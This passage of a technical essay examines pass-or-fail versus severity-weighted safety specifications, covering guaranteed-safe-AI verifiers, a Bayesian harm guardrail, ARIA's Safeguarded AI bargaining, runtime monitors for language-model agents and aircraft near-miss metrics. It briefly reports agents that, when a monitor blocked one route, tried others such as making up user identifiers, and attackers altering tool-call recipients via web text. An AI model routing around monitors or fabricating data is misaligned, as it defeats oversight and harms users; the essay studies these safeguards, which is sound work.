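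*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that nearly any utility works this way. Let y measure how good an outcome is, and let U be a utility that is bounded, increasing and right-continuous (at any jump, it takes the higher value). We can rescale U to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of gambles.

U now has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most y. So there is a random quantity V with P(V ≤ y) = U(y), and we can choose it to be independent of the policy's outcome Y. If Y takes finitely many values,

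E[U(Y)] = Σ P(Y = y) × U(y) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(V ≤ y) = P(V ≤ Y).

For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums. The expected utility of a policy is therefore the probability that its outcome meets an uncertain target V.

The same approach applies to harm with the direction reversed. If L is an uncertain limit, the utility of harm x is P(L ≥ x), the probability that the limit is at least x. The expected utility of a policy with uncertain harm X is then P(X ≤ L). A fixed limit t is the special case in which L equals t for certain.

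Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove a similar equivalence for Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities are the decision-maker's own. They conclude that nobody can tell whether a person who obeys Savage's axioms is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

Suppose the office robot's manager draws the specification at random before each run. It is "reach the goal without entering the stairwell" with probability 0.98, which is her utility for a splash, and "reach the goal without entering any hazard" with probability 0.02. The direct route satisfies the drawn specification with probability 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998, and the detour with probability 0.95. These probabilities equal her earlier expected utilities. A model checker can compute the satisfaction probability for each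 specification separately, and the weighted average of the two ranks the routes as she does.

### What the distribution has to contain

It follows from the definition that, for harms a and b with a below b,

utility of a − utility of b = P(a ≤ L < b).

How much worse one harm counts than another depends only on how likely the limit is to lie between them. For a harm of 1,000 to count as much worse than a harm of 100, the distribution over the limit needs a lot of probability between 100 and 1,000.

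If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, both of the earlier choices reverse. The certain harm of 11 has utility 0.989, compared with 0.05 for the gamble on 1,000. The certain harm of 10 has utility 0.99, compared with 0.99989 for the gamble that nearly always does no harm.

More ordinary uncertainty about the limit changes less. Suppose an engineer knows that the regulator's limit is somewhere between 8 and 12, with every value equally likely. This also reverses both choices, since a certain harm of 11 now has utility 0.25. But a certain harm of 13 has utility 0 and still ranks below a 5% chance of avoiding a harm of 1,000, so the reckless choices now begin above 12 instead of above 10. To remove them, the engineer has to assign probability to limits in the hundreds. No regulator is considering such limits, so the reason for including them is that a harm of 900 is worse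 than a harm of 100. That is a judgement about severity, which the engineer could equally well have written down as a utility.

It is unclear whether L should be treated as a real limit. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several interpretations of their benchmark. In the one closest to safety engineering, a decision-maker wants to minimise the probability of ruin but is unsure how much loss would ruin her. They admit that they find none of these interpretations fully convincing. Abbas and Matheson prefer to treat the rescaled utility purely as a statement of preference, to keep preferences separate from beliefs about what will happen.

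Keeping them separate seems safer when the limit is a physical fact. If nobody knows the load at which a beam breaks, a distribution over breaking loads gives the probability that the beam breaks, but no information about who is standing underneath.

Bordley and LiCalzi argue for targets mainly on practical grounds. They think many people find it easier to say how likely a result is to be acceptable than to put a number on its utility, and that organisations already think in targets. This could well be true of engineers who are used to limits, but they would still have to answer questions about harms far above any limit in the rulebook.

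The equivalence also requires disutility to be bounded, because otherwise it has no finite range to rescale. Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of outcomes is bounded, but someone then has to choose the bound. If the limit is spread between 0 and 1,000, for example, harms of 1,000 and 10,000 count as equally bad.

### Limits that depend on the outcome

The probability of meeting the limit is the expectation of one fixed utility of harm only if the limit is also independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that real targets often depend on the outcome, because people raise their targets when offered something promising and lower them when offered something poor. A regulator that tightened its limit for operators with good safety records would create the same kind of dependence.

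*Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) has an example in which maximising the probability of meeting a target means choosing the option with the worse distribution of payoffs. Five numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the target is the smaller of the first two. One option pays the larger of the first two numbers, and another pays the largest of the remaining three. The second option is more likely to exceed any fixed level, but it meets this target only 90% of the time, while the first option always meets it.

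### Several people's limits

Suppose two stakeholders have independent limits on harm, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Each stakeholder is risk-neutral, and is indifferent between a certain harm of 500 and an even chance of 0 or 1,000 because both have utility 0.5.

If a harm is acceptable only when it is within both limits, its utility is the product, (1 − x/1,000)². The certain 500 now scores 0.25 and the gamble still scores 0.5, so a group of two risk-neutral people who each hold a veto prefers to risk severe harm. If the harm has to be within only one of the limits, the utility is 1 − (x/1,000)², the certain 500 scores 0.75, and the group is risk-averse. Bordley and LiCalzi prove the related general results that a group of risk-seeking people is risk-seeking if it must meet everyone's target, and a group of risk-averse people is risk-averse if it needs to meet only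 one target.

This happens because the stricter limit decides the outcome under a veto. A strict limit puts more of the serious harms in the single category of "violation", where their size no longer matters, even though such a limit sounds cautious.

Stakeholders who can't agree on a distribution can instead use the method in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018). They compare pairs of risky prospects. The method then finds all the preference functions of a certain general form that fit their answers, and selects the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. Stakeholders don't have to settle on one set of numbers, though they still have to compare harms of different sizes.

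## Guaranteed safe AI and bargaining over specifications

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers would have to prove that an AI system meets a written specification, or at least put a mathematical bound on how likely it is to violate one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the family and argue for it on the grounds that testing can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left. They want assurance of the kind that society expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they build it from three parts:

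- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a guarantee that other people can audit.

The office robot is a small example. Its world model is the Markov decision process, its specification could be P≥0.9 [ ¬hazard U goal ], and PRISM could serve as the verifier.

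The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always satisfies the specification. A weaker guarantee is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning the true probability in the model is no higher than the bound. If neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of the bound that becomes correct as computing power increases.

Every such guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000.

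### What a specification can contain

Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider did, to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. A specification can be a PCTL formula, a set of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states, or a claim about what would have happened if the AI system had acted differently. It can also be a bounded reward function, which they count as a special case. They want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation, and they mention limits on how often accidents of a given size may happen.

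So the framework has room for severity. Take policies A and B from the earlier example, where A violates the specification in 1.5% of runs with a harm of 1, and B does so in 1% of runs with a harm of 10. Call these minor and major violations. A requirement of at least 98% satisfaction admits both policies. The linear inequality

1 × P(minor) + 10 × P(major) ≤ 0.02

admits A, at 0.015, and excludes B, at 0.10. A verifier that can bound the two probabilities can check this as easily as it checks the first requirement.

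But the framework doesn't require specifications to account for severity. For household robots, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans. The obvious translation into temporal logic is G ¬harm, under which a bruised shin and a broken neck are equal violations. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases, but a sharper definition would only settle which events count as harm, not how severe each one is.

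### Does relieving optimisation pressure require two values?

Dalrymple and colleagues do not allow a specification to contain an unbounded score. They explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, because this relieves optimisation pressure. Once a system has done so, it has nothing further to gain. An AI system that maximises profit can always gain by doing more, and the harder it optimises, the more likely it is to exploit a gap between what its designers wrote and what they meant.

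This is a good argument for capping the score at a level the system can reach, but not for allowing only two scores. The footnote refers to a specification's level of satisfaction, which suggests degrees. Suppose damage of up to $10,000 has utility 1, and utility then falls linearly to 0 at $1 million. A run with $10,000 of damage gets the top score, as it would under a pass-or-fail limit of $10,000, so the system is under no more pressure to reduce damage below that amount. Only the scores for violations differ, so the system would no longer accept a large risk of enormous damage for a small chance of avoiding a slight breach.

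The score has to be bounded, and the system has to be able to reach the bound. A score of 1 − 1/(n + 1) for producing n paperclips is always below 1, so every extra paperclip still raises it.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the argument. Hardly anything in the real world has a probability of exactly 1, so a system that maximises its satisfaction probability can still raise it from 99.99% to 99.999% by acquiring backup equipment or guarding against interference. Judging each trace as pass or fail therefore does not relieve the pressure to do these things. A probability threshold such as P≥0.99 would relieve it, because every policy that meets the threshold is good enough. A threshold on expected harm, such as the linear inequality above, has the same effect.

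One argument for pass-or-fail specifications is that severity weights can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies for concepts like harm can fail when a system optimises for them, so a specification may have to be highly accurate. Each weight adds another possible error, and if the weight on minor violations is too low, the system may commit a great many of them. However, a pass-or-fail formula implicitly weights all violations equally, which will often be less accurate than a rough estimate of their severity.

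### A bound on a yes-or-no harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the verifier when nobody knows the correct world model. The paper represents harm by a variable H, which is 1 if an action violates the safety specification and 0 otherwise. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail would estimate an upper bound on the probability that H = 1 and reject the action if the bound is too high.

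Bengio and colleagues compare the candidate world models, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its estimates of the probability of harm, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, the bound is safe, but the least plausible member may determine it. Their method instead multiplies each theory's plausibility, meaning its posterior probability given the data so far, by the probability of harm it predicts. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as the bound. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

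| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The guardrail uses 5%, the prediction of theory 2, rather than the average prediction of 3.1%. This bound holds if theory 1 or theory 2 is true, but it is too low if theory 3 is true.

With enough data, this error goes away. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the list of theories is countable and gives the true one some prior probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory T then eventually becomes the most plausible and stays so. From that point on, if C is the theory that the guardrail selects,

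posterior(C) × harm(C) ≥ posterior(T) × harm(T) ≥ posterior(C) × harm(T).

The first inequality holds because C has the largest product, and the second because T has the largest posterior. Dividing by posterior(C) gives harm(C) ≥ harm(T), so the guardrail's number is at least the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes.

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, as long as it is a yes-or-no event. A guardrail with a limit of 1.5% would therefore block an action with a 2% chance of scratching a car and allow one with a 1% chance of killing the driver, if both events counted as harm. But their lemma covers any bounded, non-negative function of the theory and the data, so harm(C) could instead be the expected severity of the damage. They also let the probability of harm in a given state lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If those values reflected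 severity, the probability that H = 1 would be an expected loss, much as with the uncertain limits described earlier.

### ARIA's programme

Britain's largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-created research funder. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. His sample specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unhurt had it done nothing. "Injured" is again either true or false, although a designer could set separate limits for injuries of different severity.

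ARIA announced in November 2025 that the programme was dropping its plans to fund specialised machine-learning research. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, that it has moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for modelling and verification. She considers early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where a funding round is still open according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

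The plan for specifications has changed less. Ammann still describes them as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, such as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

ARIA also wants stakeholders to have a say in these specifications. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on questions such as which "quantitative bargaining solutions" would suit stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances. One suggestion was to combine several reach-avoid specifications, which ask a system to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, into a single function that scores trajectories. Ammann remains interested in bargaining solutions, including for cases where information about people's risk attitudes is incomplete.

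None of these documents specifies what numbers the stakeholders would bargain with. Dalrymple comes closest, writing that the work on deliberation, bargaining and deployment decisions will use the programme's quantitative safety guarantees, many of which would be bounds on the probability of a violation. He gives no formula, and a function that scores trajectories could easily include severity. The example below therefore illustrates what could go wrong if stakeholders bargained with satisfaction probabilities, and does not describe ARIA's method.

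### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who would both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, u₁ and u₂. If they fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂, which together are called the disagreement point. The parties may also randomise between agreements. Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

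- No other agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- If the problem is the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- If someone replaces a party's utility u with au + b, where a is positive, the rule still selects the same agreement.
- If some agreements that the rule did not select become unavailable, its selection stays the same.

He proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than the disagreement point, it selects the one with the highest value of

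(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Even with the third condition, not every score from 0 to 1 will do. Once a stakeholder has set satisfaction at 1 and a major violation at 0, her preferences determine the utility of a minor violation. If her satisfaction score also puts a minor violation at 0, rescaling can't separate the two violations, because both become a × 0 + b = b.

She can't make her objection count for more by multiplying her score by ten either. That multiplies the product by ten for every agreement, so the ranking doesn't change.

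### Two stakeholders choose between policies A and B

Suppose one stakeholder is an operator who will lose her licence after any violation. She assigns a utility of 1 to satisfying the specification and 0 to a minor or major violation. The other is a neighbour who cares about the damage. He assigns 1 to satisfying the specification, 0.9 to a minor violation and 0 to a major one, so his losses of utility are proportional to the harms of 1 and 10. The disagreement point is 0 for both.

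All of A's violations are minor and all of B's are major. The operator's expected utility is 0.985 under A and 0.99 under B. The neighbour's is 0.985 + 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.9985 under A and 0.99 under B.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's expected utility | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Neighbour's expected utility | 0.9985 | 0.990 |
| Product of expected utilities | 0.9835 | 0.9801 |
| Product of satisfaction probabilities | 0.970 | 0.980 |

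Nash's solution selects A. If both parties bargain with satisfaction probabilities instead, each scores A at 0.985 and B at 0.99, and the solution selects B.

The operator's score is accurate in both cases because her utility really is two-valued. Only the neighbour's score is wrong. This error also hides the need to bargain, since both now appear to prefer B. Replacing Nash's solution with another rule wouldn't help, because any rule that favours a policy with higher scores for everyone selects B.

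The result depends on how mild the neighbour considers a minor violation. If its utility to him is m, A has the higher product when

0.985 × (0.985 + 0.015m) > 0.9801,

which requires m to be above about 0.67. He personally prefers A whenever m is above one third, so for values in between, Nash's solution selects B against his wishes, and the satisfaction probabilities happen to give the right answer.

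Setting the disagreement point at 0 means that failing to agree is as bad for both parties as a major violation that is sure to happen, which is an extreme assumption. If they would leave the system switched off when they fail to agree, they might both value that outcome well above 0. A remains the solution if they both value it below about 0.966, even if they can randomise between the policies. Above that, the solution is a mixture of A and B.

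A partial remedy is to let each stakeholder write a separate specification. The neighbour could choose one that only major violations breach, which A satisfies with probability 1 and B with probability 0.99. The product is then 0.985 for A and 0.9801 for B, so the bargain selects A. This works because the specification rounds the neighbour's m of 0.9 up to 1, which is more accurate than rounding it down to 0. If m were 0.5, the bargain would still select A under this specification, although B has the higher product under his true utilities (0.980 against 0.978). The neighbour could avoid rounding by drawing his specification at random, as the robot's manager did, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow distributions over specifications. With m at 0.9, he would draw the looser specification with probability 0.9, and A would satisfy the drawn specification with probability 0.9985, which equals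 his expected utility from A.

### Averages, thresholds and vetoes

Satisfaction probabilities already serve as the parties' scores in a method from multi-agent reinforcement learning, although it involves no bargaining. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, give each agent its own temporal specification and score a joint policy, for each agent, by the probability that the agent's specification is satisfied. Social welfare is the average of these scores. Their algorithm looks for the joint policy with the highest welfare, subject to the condition that no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy alone. (Such a policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, a different idea of Nash's.)

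In the paper's example, four cars approach an intersection with conflicting goals about who crosses first. The highest-scoring candidate policy lets three of them succeed, but only if the black car stays put. The algorithm rejects this policy because the black car could pull into a gap in the traffic, and chooses one in which two cars succeed. A pass-or-fail score is reasonable for goals like "cross before the green car", where how a car fails seems to matter little. For policies A and B, averaging satisfaction probabilities gives the same wrong ranking as the Nash product. B has the higher average satisfaction probability, at 0.99 against 0.985, but A has the higher average expected utility, at 0.992 against 0.99.

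Averages also depend on the size of each party's utility scale. A failure counts equally for both parties even if one would suffer a scratched bumper and the other a broken leg. Nash's solution avoids comparing utilities between people, but it also doesn't account for one party having more at stake.

Stakeholders might prefer to set minimum standards. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives each stakeholder a measure of how good a deployment is, which could be a utility or a safety score, and a threshold below which the stakeholder rejects it. Sometimes a random mixture is acceptable to everyone when no single option is. Suppose the operator requires an expected utility of at least 0.987 and the neighbour at least 0.994. The operator rejects A and the neighbour rejects B, but both accept an even mixture, which gives them 0.9875 and 0.99425 respectively. If the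 neighbour applied the same threshold to the satisfaction probability instead, he would reject every mixture, since none can exceed 0.99.

Researchers in an ARIA project on aggregating safety specifications have developed a method for larger groups (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). Each person gives a utility for every option and a threshold for what is acceptable. The simplest rule approves any option that enough people accept, but Dong and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a minority who all rank the option near the bottom.

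They therefore let a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable, if the members also agree that enough other options are better. A group with a share s of the voters must agree that more than a share 1 − s of the options are better. With ten options, 30% of voters can block one if they all prefer at least eight others. If the options are policies, these rankings can reflect severity, because the neighbour would rank A above B. But the blocking rule ignores how far apart the utilities are. Nobody gains extra power to block by exaggerating a harm, but a group facing a catastrophe also has no more power than a group of the same size facing a nuisance.

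## A monitor that predicts unsafe states in language-model agents

The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want all depend on a world model, and somebody has to supply one. For an agent that runs on a language model, one option is to learn the world model from recordings of the agent's past runs. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, take this approach with a monitor that they now call ProbGuard. It estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes if the risk is too high. (The text filter *ProbGuard*, which predicts whether a chatbot's reply will turn unsafe, is a different system.)

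### From recorded runs to a probability

The method has four steps, which Wang and Sun illustrate with a household robot and a microwave.

1. Experts choose statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of truth values is one abstract state. The experts label the state in which both are true as unsafe.
2. ProbGuard converts the recorded runs into sequences of abstract states and learns a Markov chain by counting the moves between them.
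3. PRISM computes, for each state, the probability that a run from there never reaches an unsafe state.
4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

In the microwave example, the PCTL requirement is P≤0.05 [ F unsafe ], which corresponds to a θ of 0.95. The risk at the start is 4%, so the monitor does nothing. Once the fork is in the microwave, the risk is 34%, and the monitor intervenes while the microwave is still off.

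In step 2, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could possibly follow i. The added 1, known as Laplace smoothing, gives a small probability to moves that are possible but absent from the recordings.

### Results in a household and on the road

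Only one of the two test domains involves a language model. In that domain, GPT-4o-mini directs a simulated robot through household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
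| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at θ = 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. A warning at the same threshold reduces unsafe outcomes by 65% and preserves 80% of the original completion rate. Wang and Sun also report that ProbGuard processed 12% less text than AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules at each action, but they don't compare the two systems' rates of unsafe outcomes.

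The other domain is Apollo, self-driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Wang and Sun ran seven simulated scenarios that end in a violation and measured how many seconds in advance the monitor predicted it. Their baseline, REDriver, raises an alarm when the car comes too close to violating a rule, as measured by STL robustness.

| Rule violated | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
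|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| No collision (left turn) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms in safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

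The monitor gives its longest warnings at θ = 0.7, but they are of little use because it also raises an alarm in every safe run at that setting. At θ = 0.3, where it raises no false alarms, it warns earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two.

Wang and Sun prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the agent behaves like a Markov chain on the chosen states. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving domain and 530 to about 100,000 in the household domain. The driving figures are for a version without smoothing. Wang and Sun used 30 runs per scenario or task, so, as they acknowledge, the guarantee does not apply to the learned models they tested.

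### What counts as unsafe

In the driving domain, a violation is any of the following:

- failing to stop within 10 seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead
- failing to stop within 0.2 seconds when critically close to a red light
- failing to stop within 20 seconds in a traffic jam, when the vehicle in front is slow or a junction is near
- having a collision.

The first three rules have deadlines, and ProbGuard tracks each with a countdown. If a countdown expires, the chain enters a violation state and never leaves it. A car that stops a tenth of a second late therefore ends in the same state as one that drives on through the junction. The collision rule records whether a collision has occurred, but not how serious it was. Wang and Sun's household examples of unsafe states include metal in a running microwave and a robot that leaves the kitchen for too long with the stove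 on.

Wang and Sun compute a separate probability for each driving rule but compare each one with the same θ. At θ = 0.3, the monitor allows up to a 70% chance of violating any given rule. In the left-turn scenario, a slow car has a 56.78% risk of collision when another road user with priority is ahead. The monitor does not intervene, just as it would not for the same chance of stopping late at a yellow light.

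The monitor eventually warned 0.34 seconds before the collision, compared with 15.84 seconds before the yellow-light violation. The difference comes from the traffic situation, not severity, since the warning in the other collision scenario came 12.57 seconds ahead. But with a single threshold, the designer can't get earlier warnings of collisions without also getting more alarms about yellow lights.

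### A threshold for each class of harm

Suppose intervening does 1 unit of harm and always prevents the violation, while a late stop does 2 units and a collision does 100. Intervening is worthwhile when the probability of a violation times its harm is more than 1. The monitor should therefore intervene when the chance of a late stop exceeds 50% or the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, which means a θ of 0.5 for late stops and 0.99 for collisions. It would then intervene in the left turn well before the risk reached 56.78%.

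Separate thresholds can still miss a combination of risks. With a 40% chance of a late stop and a 0.9% chance of a collision, neither threshold triggers, but the expected harm is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A single limit on expected harm, like the one that admitted policy A and excluded policy B, would trigger because 1.7 exceeds the harm caused by intervening.

Severity also affects which intervention is best. Suppose that in the household results a completed task is worth 1, a stopped run 0, and an unsafe outcome −h. Of the six settings in the table, having no monitor is best if h is below about 0.44, and the warning is best from there to about 3.1. Above 3.1 it's better to stop the robot, and above about 4 it's better not to run it at all.

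This arithmetic uses the measured results, but the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 optimistically assume that every intervention works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up user identifiers.

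Adding classes takes little computation. PRISM has to run one more query per class. Extra statements can multiply the number of abstract states, but looking up a stored probability took under 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

### Too few records of the worst outcomes

Collecting enough data is a much bigger burden. If 30 recorded runs contain no collision, the true probability of a collision could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability above p at the same confidence requires n collision-free runs, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That is about 300 runs for p = 1% and about 3,000 for p = 0.1%.

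With fewer runs, the smoothing largely determines the estimate. Suppose four states can follow the current one, one of them is a collision, and the recordings contain 30 moves out of the current state but no collision. The formula then gives a collision probability of 1/34, or 2.9%. A monitor with a 1% limit would intervene every time the car entered that state, only because of the added 1. Without smoothing, the estimated probability of that move is zero, and the monitor would ignore it. The guarantee above also permits an error of up to 0.1, which is ten times the limit.

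Wang and Sun suggest sampling methods that target high-risk conditions. These would produce more examples of severe outcomes, but engineers would have to correct for how much rarer such conditions are in normal use.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, faced the same shortage when they set separate limits for the different fields in an agent's tool calls. A tool call is a structured command, such as one to send an email or a payment. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient or a password. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold and its own limit on how often an attacker's change may get through.

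An overall limit on violations is not enough, because recipients, payment accounts and similar targets make up only about 12% of fields. A 1% limit across all fields could therefore allow violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked target field got through.

Separate limits reduced the success rate of attacks from 6.0% to zero in their main comparison. They also reduced the share of tasks completed from 27.4% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls, and from 35.0% to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. (These are estimates from recorded runs, without letting the agents respond to the intervention.)

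There was too little data to set a separate limit for passwords and other credentials. Certifying a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 examples, and the recordings from all six models contained about 91, enough to certify roughly 3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group can meet a 1% limit even if credentials alone have a much higher violation rate, so pooling brings back part of the problem that separate limits were meant to solve.

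*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods and finds that a single calibrated threshold is simple and effective. It leaves setting a different threshold at each step of a run for future work, but that refinement does not concern the severity of harm.

### How common are probabilistic and graded specifications?

Both are still unusual for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues systematically reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that 13 use temporal logic, while only ProbGuard uses probabilistic methods. That count is slightly low, because when they repeated their search, they found eleven eligible studies that the review had missed, including AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and applies probabilistic model checking to it. They rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as very uncertain because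 it comes from one study.

The review has no category for severity, so it does not count graded specifications. It does suggest combining probabilistic warnings with blocking violations that are both severe and nearly certain. Requiring near certainty seems wrong for the gravest harms, where even a small probability can justify blocking.

Several newer systems still use a pass-or-fail verdict. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles temporal-logic rules into automata that give a definite verdict on each tool call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the sources of error are correlated, but it still treats a violation as a yes-or-no event.

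Other papers sort violations into classes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a single breach of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may breach soft constraints if it recovers within k steps. Each requirement must hold with probability at least p, and p is the same for both. *RATION* (2026) blocks tool calls that break explicit rules. If a call would exceed a softer limit on cumulative activity, the system holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half to avoid repeated interruptions. *DreamGuard* (2026) can also hold an action instead of blocking it, but it does so when the evidence is weak or the risk has built up over several steps, neither of which means the harm is mild.

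*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) comes closest to a graded measure of harm. Its budget assigns each action an estimate of the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it, and blocks any action that would push the total for a whole group of agents over a limit. In a controlled study, checks on individual actions let the group exceed its limit by a factor of up to 48, while the budget kept every run with correct loss estimates within it. Mohammadi regards setting these estimates conservatively, with allowance for losses that occur together, as the main unsolved problem.

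## Near mid-air collisions as the failure event in aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers who design aircraft collision avoidance systems have relied for more than forty years on a pass-or-fail event called a near mid-air collision, or NMAC. An NMAC is usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A near miss with 90 feet of vertical separation and a crash that kills everyone on board each count as one NMAC.

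The near mid-air collision (NMAC) began as part of a graded scale. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace it to a 1968 US study group, which counted any hazardous situation with less than 500 feet between two aircraft. The group called an incident "critical" if only chance had prevented a collision, and "potential" if a collision might have followed if neither pilot had acted. In 1983 a safety study of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) adopted the critical grade and gave it its present dimensions, based mainly on aircraft size. Later papers kept the dimensions but mostly dropped the word "critical".

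*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) gives a different origin, a statistical analysis of about 4,500 near misses that pilots reported in 1968. Weinert and colleagues' account of the 100-foot vertical limit seems more likely, since they found no separate vertical limit in the 1968 group's definition.

### The risk ratio

To compare systems, researchers simulate a large set of encounters with and without each system and calculate

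risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it).

A ratio of 0.05 means that the system reduces NMACs by 95%. The system can also cause NMACs, so *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which studies pilots who spot and avoid each other, splits the ratio into two parts. The unresolved part covers NMACs that would have happened anyway, and the induced part covers those that the avoidance manoeuvre caused.

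### How ACAS X weighs a near miss

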